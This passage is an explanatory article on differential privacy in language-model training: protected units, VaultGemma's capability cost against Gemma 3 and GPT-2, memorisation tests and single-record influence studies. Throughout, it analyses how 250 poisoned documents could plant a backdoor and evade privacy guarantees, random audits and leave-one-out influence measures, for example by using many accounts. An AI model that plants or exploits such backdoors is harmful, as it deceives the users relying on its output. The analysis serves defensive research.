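Developers could protect everything one user wrote as a single unit, which Sinha and McKenna recommend where the data have a clear link to users. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, describes two ways to do this. Developers can keep only one text per user, or allow several and account for them in the privacy calculation. The guide reports that most papers on private synthetic text do not discuss their unit, which suggests that they protect single examples. Packing documents into training sequences can also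 subtly change what the unit means, according to the guide. For example, if a program joins documents end to end and then cuts them into sequences, inserting one document can shift the cuts in later ones and so change more sequences than it occupies.

A per-user guarantee would count all 250 documents as one change if they came from one identifiable user. With ε = 2, a 0.1% risk could then rise to at most 0.74%, whereas otherwise there would be no useful limit. But an attacker who opens 250 accounts counts as 250 users, and text from the open web often can't be reliably attributed to an author.

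Much private training now happens during fine-tuning. McKenna, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, present tools for tuning models privately and auditing the result. The protected unit can be small here too. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) describes a method for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that protects a single training prompt. If one person or attacker contributes k prompts, only group privacy applies to them.

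The guarantee from private fine-tuning also does not cover the pretraining data. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that personal information from pretraining remains exposed, and the guarantee does not limit the influence of poisoned pretraining records either.

### The cost in capability

VaultGemma performs much worse than Gemma 3, a non-private Google model of the same size. The technical report also compares it with a slightly larger GPT-2 model from 2019. The scores are percentages.

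| Benchmark | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The developers conclude that privately trained models are now about as useful as ordinarily trained models were five years earlier. The largest loss in the table is in general knowledge, which fits the guarantee because a model cannot learn facts that appear in very few sequences if no sequence may have much influence.

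Ramesh and colleagues found a similar loss when models wrote whole articles. They measured the share of claims that the corresponding Wikipedia article supported. For science topics, this was 39.5% for VaultGemma, 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for GPT-2. The articles dated from after 2020, so they were not in GPT-2's training data but were probably in VaultGemma's. A non-private model trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma, but with twice as many parameters, reached 50.3%.

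Fine-tuning showed a smaller effect. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a six-billion-parameter model on new articles about AI products. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of supported claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. Private fine-tuning gave 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, so at the stricter setting the model apparently gained nothing from the new articles. Protecting against 410 poisoned sequences needs an ε of 0.0056, which would require far more noise than any of these examples used, or far more data.

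### Memorisation tests examine typical records

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues tested whether VaultGemma could reproduce its training data. They gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. A continuation counted as approximate memorisation if it was within 10% of the original by edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other. VaultGemma reproduced none of the samples, even approximately, whereas every non-private Gemma model reproduced some.

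Finding no copied records in a random sample of a million would show, with 95% confidence, that the model copies fewer than about three in a million. This is good evidence about typical records but weak evidence about deliberately chosen ones. If 250 documents of average length were hidden among the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model, about 1.6 in every million documents would be poisoned, so a test of this size could easily miss them all. The test also looks only for copied text, so it might not detect a backdoor that makes the model produce new gibberish after a trigger.

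### Measuring the influence of one record

The most direct way to measure a record's influence is to train the model twice, once with the record and once without it. This takes so much compute for language models that researchers usually estimate the difference instead. A common estimate, the influence function, combines the record's gradient with the curvature of the training loss to predict how far the parameters would move.

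Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured the influence of a single record directly, at a small scale. They trained 32 GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters each, eight of them on unchanged data. For the other 24, they replaced one of the 256 rows in a single batch with a row containing a 194-token passage. They did this at step 200 of 9,536, when the learning rate was at its peak.

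The models learned the passage from this one exposure and then gradually forgot it. The loss on held-out text changed by only 0.00044, within the range of chance, but the parameters moved by up to 44% of the distance between two models trained with different random seeds. The replacement slightly changed the course of training, which ended at different parameter values with nearly the same behaviour.

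A single record can move a model's parameters a long way without conflicting with differential privacy. The record can change the result of every training run and still leave the probabilities of outcomes almost unchanged, because changing the random seed moves the parameters even further. A small change in average loss does not limit how much a record can change the model's response to one rare phrase.

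Speck and Shepard measured a few passages that nobody had designed to do harm. A study of randomly selected records could also miss harmful ones. A random sample of 10,000 documents from the poisoned corpus of 260 billion tokens would have a 98% chance of including none of the 250 poisoned ones. The study could then accurately measure a tiny average influence even though the model had a backdoor.

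If 250 poisoned documents plant a backdoor, 249 almost certainly would too, so each document's leave-one-out influence would be close to zero. Removing all 250 would eliminate the backdoor, however, so adding up the individual influences would greatly underestimate the effect of the group.
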